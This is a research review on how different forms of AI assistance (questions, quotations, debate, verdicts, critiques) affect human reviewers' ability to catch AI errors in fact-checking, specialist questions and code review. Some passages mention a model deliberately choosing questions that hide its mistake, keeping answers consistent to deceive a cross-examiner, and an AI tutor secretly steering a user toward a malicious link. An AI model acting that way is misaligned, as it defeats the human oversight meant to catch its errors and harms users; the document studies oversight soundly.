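Overall, 39% of the questions were likely to help. The average was 55% among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, so its ranking was only a modest guide to which ones to research first. Every item had at least one helpful question, which someone who worked through the whole list would have reached. But many questions would have taken much longer than three minutes to research. If question quality was the main problem, the questions should have helped more in surgery than in Lojban, but with three wrong answers per subject,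 this experiment could hardly have detected such a difference.

Recchia and colleagues also had software do the checking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, split a problem and its own answer into smaller questions and factual claims. A search tool checked the claims, and Claude then gave a final answer. This was no more accurate than asking a model directly. A program doesn't get tired or skip items on a list, so inattention can't be the only reason this kind of checking fails.

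The difficulty of the subject matter can't explain the result on its own either. People started out barely above chance, and one wrote that a legal question was too hard to understand, so they had no choice but to go with the AI. But the ten people without AI did far better than chance using only the web.

That comparison makes the verdict a more likely cause. Everyone in the main experiment had read a fluent argument for one answer before searching, and the research questions were about that argument. Someone who looks up *klaku* to check GPT-4's claim and finds it correct may never think of a consideration that GPT-4 left out. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because it had no randomly assigned group that researched the same questions without first seeing the verdict.

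GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the questions, so if it misunderstood a rule of evidence when answering, it might not have thought to ask about that rule. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about using AI for safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, where they note that shared weights and training data may make the errors in different AI outputs more correlated. Still, the experts found at least one useful question from GPT-4 for every wrong answer. The experiment didn't test questions from a different model, so it is unclear how much those would have helped. GPT-4 had also been asked to help reviewers find mistakes, whereas a model trying to get a wrong answer accepted could deliberately choose questions that wouldn't expose the mistake.

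### The missing group

There are four possible combinations of AI answers and AI-written questions, and the experiment covered three:

| | No questions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's answer shown** | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| **AI's answer hidden** | 0.73 (ten people, not randomly assigned) | Not tested |

The main comparison, in the top row, measures only what questions add to a verdict. No group received questions instead of a verdict, which is the gap at the bottom right. People in that group would have had no verdict to confirm, but they would also have lacked advice that was right three times out of four.

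To fill the gap, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the two groups in the bottom row. They would also have to rewrite the questions to work without a verdict. They could keep "What exactly does *krixa* mean?" but would have to remove the note on whether option B mistranslates crying.

Such an experiment would need more people, because scores vary more when nobody sees the AI's answer. If the standard deviation of 0.12 is typical, detecting a four-point difference with 80% probability would take about 140 people in each group. At 16 hours each, that is expensive, which may be one reason nobody seems to have done it.

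### Evidence from newer models

No replication with a newer model seems to have appeared by December 2026. The nearest experiment with human judges is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.5. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, before and after the AI argued for one of them. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a change well within chance. When two copies of the model argued for opposite statements, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. The experiment did not test open consultancy, because the single adviser was assigned the statement it argued for, and the AI did not write research questions for the participants.

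Two other recent experiments tested different kinds of help for people checking AI answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that AI-written explanations made people rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) also found that people relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, confidence and label, and that their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence. Both results make it more plausible that the verdict contributed to the problem in the GPT-4 experiment, though neither experiment tested questions.

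Newer models may well write better questions than a 2023 version of GPT-4 did. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) tested how well 11 language models write critical questions and found substantial room for improvement, but models have improved a great deal since. The paper did not establish whether such questions help people. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general, and that confirmation bias might be weaker if the reviewers were experts.

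A stronger model would also make fewer mistakes, so a replication would need harder items. If the model got 46 of the 48 right, each participant would have only two errors to catch.

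## How do questions compare with evidence, critiques and opposing arguments?

Instead of giving only a verdict, an assistant can help a reviewer by asking questions, quoting its sources, arguing both sides, naming its two most likely answers or describing a fault it has found. These forms of help reveal different amounts of the AI's own conclusion, so experiments on them give some idea of what would happen if questions replaced a verdict, an arrangement the GPT-4 experiment did not test.

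### Taking a fact-checker apart

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker and showed different parts of its output to different people. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating became the answer key.

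The fact-checker, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, went through five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It copied out the most useful quotations word for word.
4. It explained what the quotations implied for each claim.
5. It rated each claim and then the whole sentence.

To check a sentence that calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C, it might quote a recommended intake of 40 mg a day from one web page and a vitamin C content of 58.8 mg per 100 g of fruit from another, then conclude that the sentence is accurate.

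The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on every sentence. They took the most common rating as its verdict and the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence. The verdict was right for 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for online workers without help. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than people were. Jain and colleagues wanted to find out which kind of help would improve people's judgment on those 280 sentences.

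The experiment had ten conditions, with an average of 72 people in each. In one, people worked without AI. In another, they saw the AI's search queries and the results. In a third, the evidence-only condition, they also saw the quotations the AI had selected. Six conditions showed different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. In the last, people saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The AI did not ask questions in any condition.

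| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search queries and results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for both ratings | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

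The 45% is an estimate derived from the other figures in its row. For people without AI, one caption in the paper gives 69.3% instead of 67.3%, but only 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.

The last column shows the error-catch rate. People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did slightly better overall than people without AI but caught far fewer of the AI's errors, even though everyone who got help had read several warnings that the AI's output could be misleading. Evidence alone was the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right, and people did no worse with it when the AI was wrong.

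The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm from verdicts. The benefit had a p-value of 0.023, but with nine forms of help compared against no help, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a value below about 0.006. The drop in error-catching among people who saw the verdict with its reasoning had a p-value below 0.001, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

Showing people only the AI's verdict also helped when the AI was right and did not significantly reduce how often they caught its errors, but it did not clearly raise overall accuracy. People caught significantly fewer errors when the verdict came with the AI's confidence or with its quotations and reasoning. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' earlier finding that fluent explanations make people accept wrong answers more often.

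Quotations may help even when the verdict is wrong, because the AI can find the right passage and then misread it. In the drug trial example, the AI might correctly quote the number of deaths in each group and still conclude that the drug halved them. An editor who sees only the quotation can check that claim by dividing the numbers. But the AI also chooses what to quote. If it quotes only passages about the combined total of deaths and hospital admissions, they won't help the editor check whether the drug halved deaths.

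Of the ten conditions, the one with search queries and results is most like a question-asking assistant. A query such as "recommended daily value of vitamin C" is practically a question, and people also got pages that might answer it. They spent longer on each sentence than people in any other condition, but their accuracy did not clearly change.

Jain and colleagues also offered some people a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they rated at least 80% of their sentences correctly. Among people without AI, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, a barely significant difference. It did not reduce overreliance among people who saw the verdict and reasoning. With the bonus, people who saw evidence were right 72.4% of the time and people without AI 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the benefit of evidence may therefore come from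 prompting people to look more carefully, which motivated reviewers do anyway.

### Sending people only the doubtful items

Jain and colleagues chose those 280 sentences because they wanted to divide the work between people and the AI. They accept the AI's verdict when its confidence is above 62%, and otherwise ask several people and take the majority rating. This makes sense if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and if the sentences it finds hard are not also hard for people. Both conditions roughly held here.

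The AI was right on about 92.4% of the other 1,638 sentences. If h is the accuracy of the human majority on the 280, then

overall accuracy = (1,638 × 0.924 + 280 × h) / 1,918

Without assistance, h was 71.3%, which gives an overall accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. A later group saw the search results and quotations and reached a majority accuracy of 84.5%, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. The combination was more accurate than either the AI or people alone, which is rare in experiments where the AI is the better judge.

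However, this comparison favours evidence. Jain and colleagues let everyone from the earlier experiments take part in the later group, so many of its members had practised the task, which the team acknowledges may partly explain the high score. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, and a threshold chosen this way usually works less well on new material.

Routing also misses errors in the verdicts the AI is confident about. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were among the 1,638 sentences it was confident about. No human looks at those sentences, so even perfect reviewers would catch fewer than half of the errors. To estimate how many errors get through, an organisation would have to check a random sample of the confident verdicts too.

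On a wider range of tasks, routing barely improved accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini and more than 400 online workers on tasks ranging from science questions and long stories to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. On the 952 items used for the final comparison, GPT-5 mini was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. Routing raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers. Always knowing whether to trust the person or the AI would have raised it to 77.8%.

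On the transcripts about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than a coin toss at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so a rule that calls in a human when the AI is unsure could not work there. Human help would have been most useful on these transcripts, because people and the AI tended to miss different things. In one set of transcripts, people noticed when a chatbot was manoeuvring someone into giving away an email address, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links.

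### Practised reviewers gained nothing

Jain and colleagues then ran a third wave with the same pool of workers, who by then had considerable fact-checking experience. Without any help, they were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, about as often as less practised workers who had been given evidence.

Evidence no longer had a detectable effect on these workers' accuracy. The complete output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate, at 70.0%. The same output without the confidence score had no significant effect. When the researchers combined the practised workers' majority ratings with the AI's confident verdicts, overall accuracy was 90.3% if the workers had no help, 90.5% if they saw evidence and 88.9% if they saw the complete output.

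Expertise was not the only thing that had changed for the people in this wave, and some took part in several conditions, so this comparison is less clean than the earlier one. Still, it suggests that evidence helped beginners do what they later learned to do unaided through practice. If so, there is reason to doubt that questions would help an experienced editor, who already knows to ask what the trial counted. The comparison also suggests that a company should repeat its tests as its reviewers improve, because help that worked in the first month may be useless or harmful in the sixth.

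### Evidence beside a verdict

In Jain's best condition, reviewers got evidence instead of a verdict. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied what happens when reviewers get both. Their 208 participants assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never produces as much energy as it took to build. An AI called each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could always open two evidence documents with one click on the same screen.

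One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, and the third saw neither. For each claim, people could use the AI's prediction or say that the claim needed more research.

| | Used a correct prediction | Used a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 76% | 39% |
| Uncertainty explained | 71% | 32% |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |

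The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's predictions. Participants could tell good predictions from bad ones to some extent, but they still used more than a third of the wrong ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence kept the explanations from causing overreliance. This is possible, but every participant had the evidence and saw the verdict, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of either.

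The clearest lesson is that convenience affects how much people check sources. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study seldom opened the links to sources, but in this study 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The share was 83% among people who saw no explanation and just over half among those who saw one, so the explanation seems to have replaced some of the reading. People who trusted the AI less relied on the documents more.

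In an early trial with a handful of people, participants who were asked whether a claim was true concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, so after three interviews they changed the task to a choice about using its prediction and added a five-minute limit. This is only a hint, but designers could easily follow it up. Asking an editor "Is this sentence true?" may direct more attention to the evidence than asking "Do you accept the AI's verdict?"

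Evidence can also mislead. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources so that people would not judge by reputation, and some participants then treated the presence of statistics as a sign of quality. An editor who judged the drug trial that way would be wrongly reassured by the "50%" figure.

### Arguments for both answers

An AI can also hide which answer it prefers by showing the case for each one. In scalable oversight, this is called debate. Two copies of an AI argue opposite sides, and a person judges between them. Its supporters hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, so that a judge who could not answer the question alone can still pick the better argument.

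Debate has had mixed results. According to summaries by Jain and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues, it has helped mainly where the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as the text of a story. Debate has also beaten a single AI adviser when researchers made that adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. In the condition that Jain and colleagues modelled on debate, people were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people without AI, though the difference could be due to chance. They didn't catch fewer errors, but they made no clear use of the AI's correct verdicts. The two outputs together were twice as long as any other form of help, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides, so people may have skipped the text.

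Recchia and colleagues ran a similar experiment before their trial of research questions. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. Everyone could chat freely with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and press a button to ask it the original question. Half first read an argument by the model for each of the two answers. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's direct answer was right for three of each person's four.

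People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and people who had not were right 69% of the time. The planned tests did not show that the arguments improved accuracy, and neither group beat the 75% that people would have scored by copying GPT-3.5's direct answers. But readers of both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when it was wrong. This gain is encouraging because it came without a detectable loss on the items the model got right. However, the researchers had not planned that analysis, and each person saw only one item the model got wrong.

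People ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases that began with a wrong one, an error-catch rate of 38%. In 20 of those 72, GPT-3.5 happened to support the right answer during the chat, so there was no error left to catch. A few others came from slips, prior knowledge, a forbidden outside source or apparent luck. In the remaining 40, or 21% of the wrong answers, people caught the error by getting the model to contradict itself or by piecing together the right answer from its replies.

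Recchia and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who used weaker AI models as judges. In both studies, hearing both sides gave no consistent advantage overall but helped when the AI's preferred answer was wrong. In Kenton's study, it also made judges less accurate when that answer was right.

The results of the two experiments with people are consistent if opposing arguments mainly weaken a verdict's influence, much as reasons against a price weakened its influence on the car experts. In Recchia's experiment, people could get a verdict from the chatbot, which the arguments could then counteract. In Jain's, the AI took neither side, and the arguments mostly gave people more to read.

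The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a related design called "evaluative AI" in 2023. As Warren and colleagues describe it, the system gives evidence for and against every possible answer without recommending one. Such an assistant would show the editor the trial's 50% figure as evidence for the sentence and point out, as evidence against it, that the figure includes hospital admissions.

Jain and colleagues say that their result for evidence agrees with Miller's proposal for evaluative AI, and it does support leaving out the recommendation. But the quotations in their experiment were not sorted into evidence for and against each rating, and the condition that presented two opposing cases was one of the least successful. A fair test of evaluative AI would compare short, sorted evidence with the same evidence unsorted.

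### The two likeliest answers

An assistant can also reveal part of its verdict by naming two candidate answers. Xu and colleagues tried this on the items where GPT-5 mini was least confident. The model gave its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, and people then answered for themselves. On the 122 items in the final comparison, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

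| | No suggestions | Two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Model's main answer right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's main answer wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from the 46 items the model got right. The smaller rise on the other items could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right, so giving two suggestions did not stop people from treating one as the answer.

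Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. It would not count as overreliance under the definition that Jain and colleagues used, because people with suggestions did no worse on the model's errors than people without them. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the first is about whether people follow wrong advice and the second is about whether the advice leaves them worse off. Some people in the group without suggestions may also have had AI advice, which complicates the comparison. They could search the web and even use other AI tools, provided they did not rely on them exclusively.

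The same study also tested a condition closer to question-asking. GPT-5 mini split each item into about nine smaller tasks, answered them, and asked people to answer the ones it was unsure about. It then combined all the answers into a final one. Accuracy did not change significantly, whether the model's own answer had been right or wrong.

This is weak evidence about question-asking assistants, because the AI made the final judgment and people only supplied parts of it. The paper is also inconsistent about whether people saw the model's proposed answers to the smaller tasks. They did according to its description of the interface, but not according to its analysis.

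In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get someone to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5 mini split the case into ten tasks on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none on whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. On all three sets of deception transcripts, the method got every item in the comparison wrong. It did better on questions that needed several facts in sequence, each of which a person could look up. The smaller tasks helped people only when one of them covered what decided the answer.

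### Critiques and cross-examination

A critique is a statement of what is wrong with an answer. For the invoice function, it might read, "Nothing here checks that the invoice belongs to the customer." The best-known critic model is CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 to critique AI-generated code. In Jain and colleagues' summary of the results, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. They also mention a trade-off, in which a critic that reports more real faults tends to report more imaginary ones.

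Later research cast doubt on whether AI critics can find the subtle faults that matter most. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models often failed to find an input that would break a slightly wrong program, even when they could solve the programming problem themselves. Newer models are much better programmers, so the gap between these two abilities has probably changed.

A critique of code is easier to check than a verdict because it identifies a fault, and a programmer can read the code to see whether the fault is there. But the programmer also learns from the critique that the AI thinks the code is bad, which they would not learn from an open question.

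The person can also question the AI. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022, in the experiment that Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed, and people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Participants reported asking for specific facts before asking for an answer, putting each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, and starting new conversations to see whether its answers would contradict each other.

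The reanalysis linked longer conversations about factual questions to lower accuracy. A repeat of Bowman's experiment showed the same pattern more strongly, with an average of 3.6 messages before right answers and 5.8 before wrong ones. People ask more about things they find difficult, so this doesn't show that asking questions did harm. When people had to answer questions about a long text, the average was 4.5 messages before both right and wrong answers. The theory that people answered what they knew and deferred on the rest does not explain why human and AI together also did well on that task.

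Recchia's experiment with GPT-3.5 was a stricter test of cross-examination. The researchers taught Bowman's strategies to all 192 participants and chose topics on which few people could rely on their own knowledge. The participants did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 alone. Catching the model in a contradiction worked for some of them, but newer models contradict themselves less often, and a model trying to deceive could keep its answers consistent.

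Cross-examination also requires the reviewer to know what to ask. A question-asking assistant is meant to supply the questions, and it gives them to the reviewer, who can look for answers outside the AI's own account.

### Where questions would fit

The table lists these forms of help by how much they reveal about the AI's verdict, from least to most. The changes are in percentage points, compared with people who got no such help.

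| Form of help | What it reveals about the verdict | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for both ratings (Jain and colleagues) | Nothing, unless one side is better argued | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search queries and results (Jain and colleagues) | Very little | No clear change | No clear change |
| Selected quotations (Jain and colleagues) | A hint, from the AI's choice of quotations | +8 | No clear change |
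| Two likeliest answers (Xu and colleagues) | That it is probably the first of two | +17 | No clear change |
| Verdict alone (Jain and colleagues) | The conclusion | Clear gain | No clear change |
| Verdict with quotations and reasoning (Jain and colleagues) | The conclusion and the grounds for it | +15 | About −16 |

A critique would rank near the bottom, because it gives a conclusion and a reason whenever it reports a fault. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the sizes of the changes are only roughly comparable.

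Broadly, the more of the AI's verdict people see, the more they benefit when it is right, but the forms of help that reveal the most also do the most damage when it is wrong. If questions follow this pattern, an open question such as "What did the trial count?" should work like the search queries near the top. It would not lead the editor to adopt the AI's errors, but it might not help much either. A leading question should work like a verdict. The logic experiment by Danry and colleagues fits this prediction, since its questions strongly hinted at the view of an AI that was always right, and people's accuracy rose.

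The pattern does not fully explain why quotations helped and search results didn't, since quotations reveal only a little more. Quotations probably helped because they give people the relevant fact. A question gives people only a place to look, so its value should depend on how hard the fact is to find. "How many people died in each group?" might work almost as well as a quotation if the trial report has a clear table of deaths. If the editor has to search 80 pages, the question might work no better than a list of search results.

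The order also doesn't account for whether a form of help replaces a verdict or is added to one. Opposing arguments had no detectable effect in Jain's experiment, where there was no single verdict, but seemed to help people catch errors in Recchia's, where the chatbot would give one. If help works better when added to a verdict, questions should also have helped in the GPT-4 trial. They didn't, perhaps because they prompted people to check the AI's argument without offering a case for the other answer.

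Jain's design could test the prediction with two more groups. The fact-checker already splits each sentence into claims and writes search queries, and software could turn these into questions. One group would get only the questions, and the other would also get the selected quotations that answer them. If the second group did no better than people who saw quotations alone, the questions would be adding nothing to the evidence and could be dropped.

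## Do questions help people review code?

Unlike a fact-checker, who starts with a sentence to check, a code reviewer has to find the faulty lines in a change that may be hundreds of lines long before judging them. An assistant that comments on some of the lines therefore affects where the reviewer looks as well as what the reviewer concludes.

In most software teams, a programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, which shows the lines to add and remove, usually with a short description. Colleagues read it, comment on particular lines, and approve it or ask for changes. They look for bugs, but they also learn how the code works and why the author wrote it that way. Reviewers commonly ask questions, and the author normally answers them.

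### When an AI wrote the code

AI-written code makes this exchange harder. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that the changes are usually larger, that reviewers can't ask the author about intent, and that the AI presents risky and harmless lines with the same confidence. A language model will give a reason for a change if asked, but it may have made the reason up afterwards. The programmer who submitted the change may not know the reason either.

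In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in the summer of 2026. Developers reported that pull requests had become larger and more numerous, and that some authors took too little responsibility for what they submitted. Of the 322 who compared their reviews with those from before AI-assisted coding, 71% agreed that they now focused more on design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they spent more effort checking that a change solved the right problem. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviews of AI-written code involved 11.8% more rounds of discussion than reviews of human-written code.

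Many teams have added AI reviewers to cope. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 such tools on GitHub, where programmers share and review code. When someone opens a pull request, a typical tool compares the new code with the old, sends the differences to a language model, and posts the model's reply as a comment. Some tools comment on the whole pull request, others on a file or a few lines. Eleven give the model some context, such as the pull request's title. The other five send only the changed code, which rarely shows what the change must not allow.

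AI code review tools mostly make statements rather than ask questions. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, over 95% of the AI's comments concerned defects or improvements, while human reviewers also commented on testing, shared knowledge and whether they understood the code. Developers adopted 56.5% of the human suggestions and 16.6% of the AI's. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap with earlier tools. Developers may ignore good advice, so these figures don't show how many of the AI's comments were wrong.

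### One comment can be a useful reminder

In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether one reviewer's comment changes which bugs the next reviewer finds. They expected people who saw a comment about one type of bug to find more bugs of that type but fewer of other types.

The 85 participants, most of them programmers, each reviewed one of two short Java changes. Each change had three bugs, two of the same type and one of another. About half saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers then counted how many people found each of the other two bugs.

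The comment on the first change was about a missing check for "null", Java's marker for an absent value. Without such a check, a null value can crash the program. Reviewers rarely look for this problem in values passed to a function, because they assume the code supplying the values has checked them. The comment on the second change was about a wrong result in an unusual case, which reviewers normally look for.

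| Bug to find | Saw the comment | Saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| First change: another missing null check | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change: a wrong result | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change: another wrong result | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change: a null problem | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment clearly helped only with the bug that people would not otherwise have thought about. That effect is too large to be due to chance, but 38 developers are too few to measure it precisely.

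Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments don't distract reviewers from other bugs, but the evidence for this is weaker. Across both changes, 63% of the reviewers who saw a comment found the bug of the other type, compared with 71% of those who saw none. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from a 28 percentage point drop to an 11 point rise.

The comment in this experiment was a statement from a supposed colleague. A question such as "What happens if this value is null?" might remind reviewers of the same type of bug, and an assistant could ask it without having found such a bug.

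### A long list of comments narrows the search

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) gave reviewers a list of comments from an AI. Their 29 participants, all but one of them working developers, completed 72 reviews of small Java or Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 faults across the 12 programs, ranging from duplicated code to wrong calculations.

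Participants did a third of the reviews without AI help. Another third began with a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, which participants could edit. The rest began with a review that correctly listed every planted fault. The researchers wrote this review themselves but told participants it was generated automatically.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
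| Problems in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, added by the reviewer | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted faults found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews already included 42% of the planted faults on average. If people had kept those and found half of the rest, which is about what people without AI managed, they would have ended up with 71% (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5) instead of the actual 50%. The faults that ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too, so 71% is probably too much to expect. But the shortfall fits the researchers' observation that people concentrated on the places ChatGPT had commented on and found hardly any other planted faults.

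One of the faults ChatGPT missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for hexadecimal (base 16). A reviewer who let this through because nothing on the list pointed to it would make an error of omission. The longer reviews didn't make up for such misses, because much of the extra material was minor. When two outside developers rated severity on a scale from 1 to 3, the planted faults averaged 2.2 and the other problems ChatGPT had raised averaged 1.6.

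The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. Even a list of every planted fault saved no time, because people had to read each comment and check it against the code.

People found as many planted faults with ChatGPT's review as without it. A later paper, *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), therefore overstates the result when it describes the experiment as showing that starting from an AI review is counterproductive. The data don't show that the review was harmless either. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, its effect is near zero, but the margin of error is wide enough that the review could have lowered a 50% chance of finding a fault to 33% or raised it to 66%.

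Today's models would find far more than 42% of such faults. People kept nearly all the comments in the reviews that listed every planted fault, which gives some idea of how they would treat a much better tool. But because those reviews left none out, the experiment can't show whether reviewers would have noticed the one serious bug that an otherwise excellent tool missed.

The two experiments are compatible because Spadini and colleagues showed people a single comment, while ChatGPT's reviews listed almost nine problems on average, enough to fill much of a reviewer's time. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before seeing an automated review.

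### Who asks whom?

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of AI assistant at the Swedish software company WirelessCar. Ten employees each reviewed two of the company's real pull requests, one with each assistant.

The "co-reviewer" summarised the change and listed possible concerns before the reviewer began reading, and the reviewer could then ask it about them. The "interactive assistant" gave no summary or warnings and only answered the reviewer's questions. The researchers designed it this way partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that flagged lines draw attention away from the rest of the code.

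Participants generally preferred the co-reviewer, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code, though they worried about false alarms and how far to trust it. The study didn't count the bugs they found. Their preference is weak evidence that they reviewed better, because in the experiment with photographs of meals, people did best when the AI was wrong if they used the designs they liked least.

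With both assistants, it was the person who asked the questions. That differs from a question-asking assistant, and from the quizzes that some teams now give authors:

| Arrangement | Who asks | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code review | The reviewer | The author |
| Both WirelessCar assistants | The reviewer | The AI |
| A quiz before the code is accepted | An AI or a colleague | The author |
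| A question-asking review assistant | The AI | The reviewer |

As with cross-examination, a reviewer who has never thought about who owns an invoice won't ask the interactive assistant whether the code checks ownership.

### One pull request, three prompts

Suppose the invoice function from the earlier examples arrives in a new version, in a pull request called "Let customers download invoices":

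```
def download_invoice(user, n):
    if not user.logged_in:
        return "Please log in"
    return make_pdf(invoices.find(n))
```

The function still doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the customer. The AI reviewer has missed this, but it has noticed that `n` is a poor name for an invoice number. It could respond in three ways:

| What the assistant writes | What the reviewer probably checks |
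|---|---|
| "Ready to merge after one small fix: rename `n` to `invoice_number`." | Whether `n` is a bad name |
| "Would another programmer know what `n` means here?" | Whether `n` is a bad name |
| "What must this change never let a customer do, and which line prevents it?" | Whether the code stops customers from doing something forbidden |

A reviewer who sees the verdict agrees that the name is poor, asks the author to change it and approves the rest. The question about the flagged line leaves out "ready to merge", so the reviewer has no conclusion to adopt. But it still draws attention to the same harmless name rather than to the bug, and the reviewer may well approve the function with the bug still in it.

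The AI can ask the last question without having found anything. If the reviewer answers "download someone else's invoice", the next step is to look for the line that prevents it, and there isn't one. Because the bug is something missing from the code, a comment on an existing line probably wouldn't reveal it unless the AI had already worked out what was missing.

This question can fail too. A reviewer might answer "download an invoice without logging in", find the line that prevents that, and approve the code. A more specific question, such as "Where does the code check who owns the invoice?", would be harder to get wrong, but the assistant would need to know that ownership matters. A company could solve this by writing a few fixed questions for every change that touches customers' data.

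It also matters whether the question replaces the comment about `n` or appears beside it. A reviewer who sees both may deal with the comment first, because it is easier, and feel that the review is nearly done. The software could hide the comment until the reviewer has answered the question. Meta has also hidden AI suggestions from reviewers, but for a different reason. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which reviews took longer when reviewers could see AI-written fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes on reviewers' screens, so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to.

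### No direct comparison

A search found no trial comparing how many defects people found with AI-written questions and with AI-written comments, though one may exist. The closest thing is a proposal, *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026), which argues that AI review tools should ask questions that fit the context, help reviewers weigh trade-offs, and stay silent or call in a person when appropriate. It suggests judging the tools partly by whether they help developers clarify what a change is for. That would be useful to measure, but an assistant could do it well and still leave the hole in the invoice function, so a trial should count defects too.

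The indirect evidence suggests that a question is most likely to help if it reminds reviewers of a type of fault they wouldn't otherwise look for, and if they see it before any list of comments. The first condition rests mainly on one result from 38 developers, and the second on the narrowing that Tufano and colleagues observed. Questions added to a verdict seem less likely to help, since they didn't in the trial with GPT-4's specialist answers. The evidence doesn't show how many more bugs reviewers would catch.

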